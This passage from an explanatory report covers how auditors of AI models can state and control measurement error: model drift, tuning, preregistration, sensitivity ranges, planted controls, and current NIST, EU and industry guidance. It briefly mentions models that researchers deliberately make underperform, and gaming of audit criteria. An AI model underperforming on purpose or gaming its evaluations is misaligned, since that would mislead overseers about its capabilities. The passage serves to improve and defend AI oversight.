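Secret test questions make such training harder, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance, starting with models that process both images and text. Secret questions don't protect a judge whose weaknesses are public. In that case, the auditor needs fresh human labels for the audited model's own answers, as with judges whose error rates differ between models.

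### When the audited model no longer exists

An audit can become outdated quickly, even when the auditor and the company are both honest. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

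None of the four models from 2025 was still available and unchanged a year later. Their providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the difference was only about four fifths as large as in 2025. The successors to the 2025 models also favoured these founders, by different amounts. One of them did so in deciding whether to invest, not in how much to invest.

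The direction of the preference was much more stable than its size, and was the same in every run of every model. In October 2026, Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches and found the preference in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from one model. An auditor who had reported in 2025 that these models favour elite universities would still have been right a year later, but an estimate of how much they favour them would no longer have been accurate.

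Providers decide when such changes happen. Their documents promised between zero and six months' notice, but in both cases Facchini could check, the providers gave less than they promised. New York City, by contrast, accepts an audit of an automated hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

Facchini measured changes in the models' behaviour, not in the error of the test. But anyone who calibrated a test on these four models in 2025 would have had to assume, a year later, that the test's error was the same for their successors, or for a model that had changed under the same name. Four models and one task are also a small sample, and Facchini cites mixed evidence from other tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics and code very differently in June 2023 than in March, but GPT-3.5's answers in tests of 18 common biases in managers' decisions were largely consistent between an early and a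 late version.

Facchini suggests auditing whole families of models, having providers label every response with the exact version that produced it, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Both proposals mean more audits, and an auditor can't detect every model change without the provider's help. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid such changes by continuing to use the audited copy.

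### The case for tuning

A tuned estimate can still be more accurate, as the break-even calculation showed. A company that wants the most accurate figure for its own decisions and has good reason to trust its staff may sensibly use the tuned procedure, even though an outsider couldn't check it.

Fixed procedures also go out of date. For example, an auditor bound to the original set-up for GPT-4 Turbo would have missed most of the buffer overflows that the model could exploit with a newer scaffold. The Network recommends that evaluators grade every model's answers in the same way, but says they may have to prompt models differently to find out what each is capable of.

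An auditor can adapt a procedure and still state its error, by tuning it on reference models and fixing the settings before seeing the audited one. Suppose they try ten settings on eight models whose true values they know, and keep the most accurate. They then test that setting on four other reference models, and find errors of −1, 0, 2 and 3 units. The average is 1, so they will subtract 1 from later results. The four errors have a standard deviation of 1.83, and the average is itself uncertain by half as much, so the uncertainty of the correction for a new model is

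√(1.83² + 0.91²) = 2.04

Run-to-run scatter adds to this, and four reference models give only a rough figure. But the procedure is now a known-bias estimator, even though the auditor arrived at it by tuning. An outsider has to check when the auditor fixed the settings and whether they then measured the error on cases they hadn't used for tuning, both of which dated records can establish.

This works only where reference models exist and resemble the audited one.

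### Specifying settings in advance

The simplest way to create such a record is to write down the whole procedure before testing the model, which researchers call *preregistration*. The Network considers it best practice. Evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before working with the model. The plan should state the estimand, every setting, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run, and what the evaluators will do if the result looks absurd.

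A plan takes time to write and makes it harder to react to surprises. If the chosen prompt turns out to confuse the model, the auditor has to report a poor measurement or depart from the plan. A departure does little harm if readers can see it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) dropped a planned check by human reviewers. As their plan specified for that case, they renamed their metric and withdrew the claims that depended on the check. Without the plan, readers might never have learned that those claims were weaker than intended.

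An auditor can specify an audit in advance and still keep the questions secret. The auditor publishes the method and the stated error, and leaves the questions and private labels with a third party who confirms the date and releases them later. Preregistration can't correct a bias, so an auditor who commits to a biased procedure and follows it honestly will still get a biased result.

### Reporting a sensitivity range

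When nobody can say which setting is best, the auditor can report the range of results from all the defensible ones. This *sensitivity range* removes the advantage of picking a favourite setting. In the ten-settings example, the auditor would report "11 to 29" instead of "11".

The main burden is computing time. With six settings and three reasonable options for each, there are 729 combinations. The auditor can instead run 59 combinations chosen at random, which have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the highest 5 percent of results. That still takes 59 times as much computing time as a single run.

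Wording is one setting worth varying. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. AI agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service that stopped responding, but could fail when a user phrased the same request differently.

A range may also be too wide to be useful. A range of 11 to 29 helps a regulator whose limit is 40 but not one whose limit is 20. The range is also not a confidence interval, because all the settings may share a bias. A developer could leave out settings that give unfavorable results, or add poor ones until the range is too wide to rule anything out. The auditor should therefore fix the list of defensible settings before seeing any results.

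### Reference models and controls

Auditors can make their own reference cases by training a model to have a known property. For example, they could train a copy of the audited model to give harmful answers to 5 percent of requests, then check whether their procedure finds that rate. They need the model's weights or a service that lets them train it, and they have to confirm that the training produced the intended rate. Even then, the procedure may work better on a flaw they trained in than on one that arose by itself. The same concern applies to models that researchers deliberately make underperform.

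A cheaper version needs no training. In the earlier example, a judge that catches 90 percent of harmful answers flagged 6.7 percent of a model's output. If the auditor replaces a random 5 percent of the answers with ones that people have already labelled harmful, the judge should flag

0.95 × 6.7 + 0.05 × 90 = 10.9 percent

If the method flags only 8 percent, it is catching about a third of the planted answers, and the auditor knows something is wrong. Chemists test their methods similarly, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample. The planted answers may be more obvious than the model's own, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

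A *negative control* is a case where the right answer is zero. For example, an auditor who compares two models can also submit one of them twice under different names. Any difference between the two results beyond ordinary scatter is an error in the procedure. This check takes one extra run and can detect only false differences, so a broken procedure that always returns zero will pass.

Li and colleagues found such a fault in their own software. They were testing whether five safety benchmarks measure what they should, by making small changes to the questions and recording how much two small language models' responses changed. For two of the benchmarks, one kind of formatting change never reached the models, because the program made it in a field that the scoring software didn't read. When they checked the edited questions with an older part of the software, nearly all had changed, but none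 had changed in the version that the models received, so the models would have looked perfectly stable.

While repairing this, Li and colleagues introduced another bug that also set the measured changes to exactly zero, and they noticed it only when they inspected the scorer's detailed output. A reader could not have detected either fault from the final numbers. A *positive control*, such as an edit that reverses the correct answer, would have shown that the procedure couldn't register any change. Li and colleagues describe one group's software, so their work doesn't establish how common such faults are.

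### Reruns by a second party

A second team that runs the same software will reproduce its bugs. To find those bugs, the team has to write its own version from the published description, which can cost nearly as much as the original audit. The developer also has to give more people confidential access to the model, and the provider may have retired the model by the time anyone disputes the audit.

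Reanalysing saved records is cheaper. The Network advises evaluators to keep the model's full inputs and outputs, the judge's verdicts, the exact versions of the model and the code, and a list of the settings they tried and rejected. With these, a second party can find mistakes in the scoring and statistics, as outsiders could have found the penalty in METR's software. The second party can also see whether the auditor tried 20 prompts and reported one, but can't tell whether the model gave the auditor the same answers it gives its users.

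### What current rules ask for

Current guidance covers scatter more thoroughly than bias. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guide to automated benchmarks. According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft covers uncertainty and identifies the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions as two sources of variation. It also warns that the prompt format and the test environment may shift results systematically in ways that the statistics miss, and it discusses sensitivity analyses. An evaluator who follows the draft will therefore report an uncertainty and qualify their claims, but that uncertainty may not include an estimate of bias.

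NIST has since drafted *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which deals with another kind of test, studies of how much AI improves people's ability to do something. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI.

The Network's guidance comes closer to recommending that an estimator's bias be known. Besides reporting standard errors or confidence intervals, it says, evaluators should check the grader for bias and compare its verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. If they publish the comparison, readers have a stated error for the grader. The guidance doesn't recommend a similar figure for the whole measurement, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

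The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). An evaluator can hardly show either kind of validity without discussing systematic error, but could discuss it without giving a number.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

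These levels depend on access and on how much the auditor takes on trust, so they mainly address interested parties and manipulation. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics and protect their criteria from gaming. Their summary of what an audit report should contain lists scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, but not measurement error. An audit could therefore reach a high level of assurance about a company's honesty and still rely on a judge that nobody has calibrated.

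In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan points out that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published list of commitments doesn't mention measurement error.

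None of this matches the NRC's rule that companies must test realistic reactor models against experiments. AI regulators would find it harder to impose such a rule, because many properties have no reference yet to test the procedure against. Automated judges do have one, so an auditor could state their error rates now.

Closer access could make these checks easier as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. An evaluator such as METR, working inside a company, could label a random sample of the audited model's answers, train reference copies of the model, and confirm that the tested model is the one users get. But such access doesn't require the evaluator to publish an error for any of its measurements. Companies hiring auditors could add that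 requirement to the contract.
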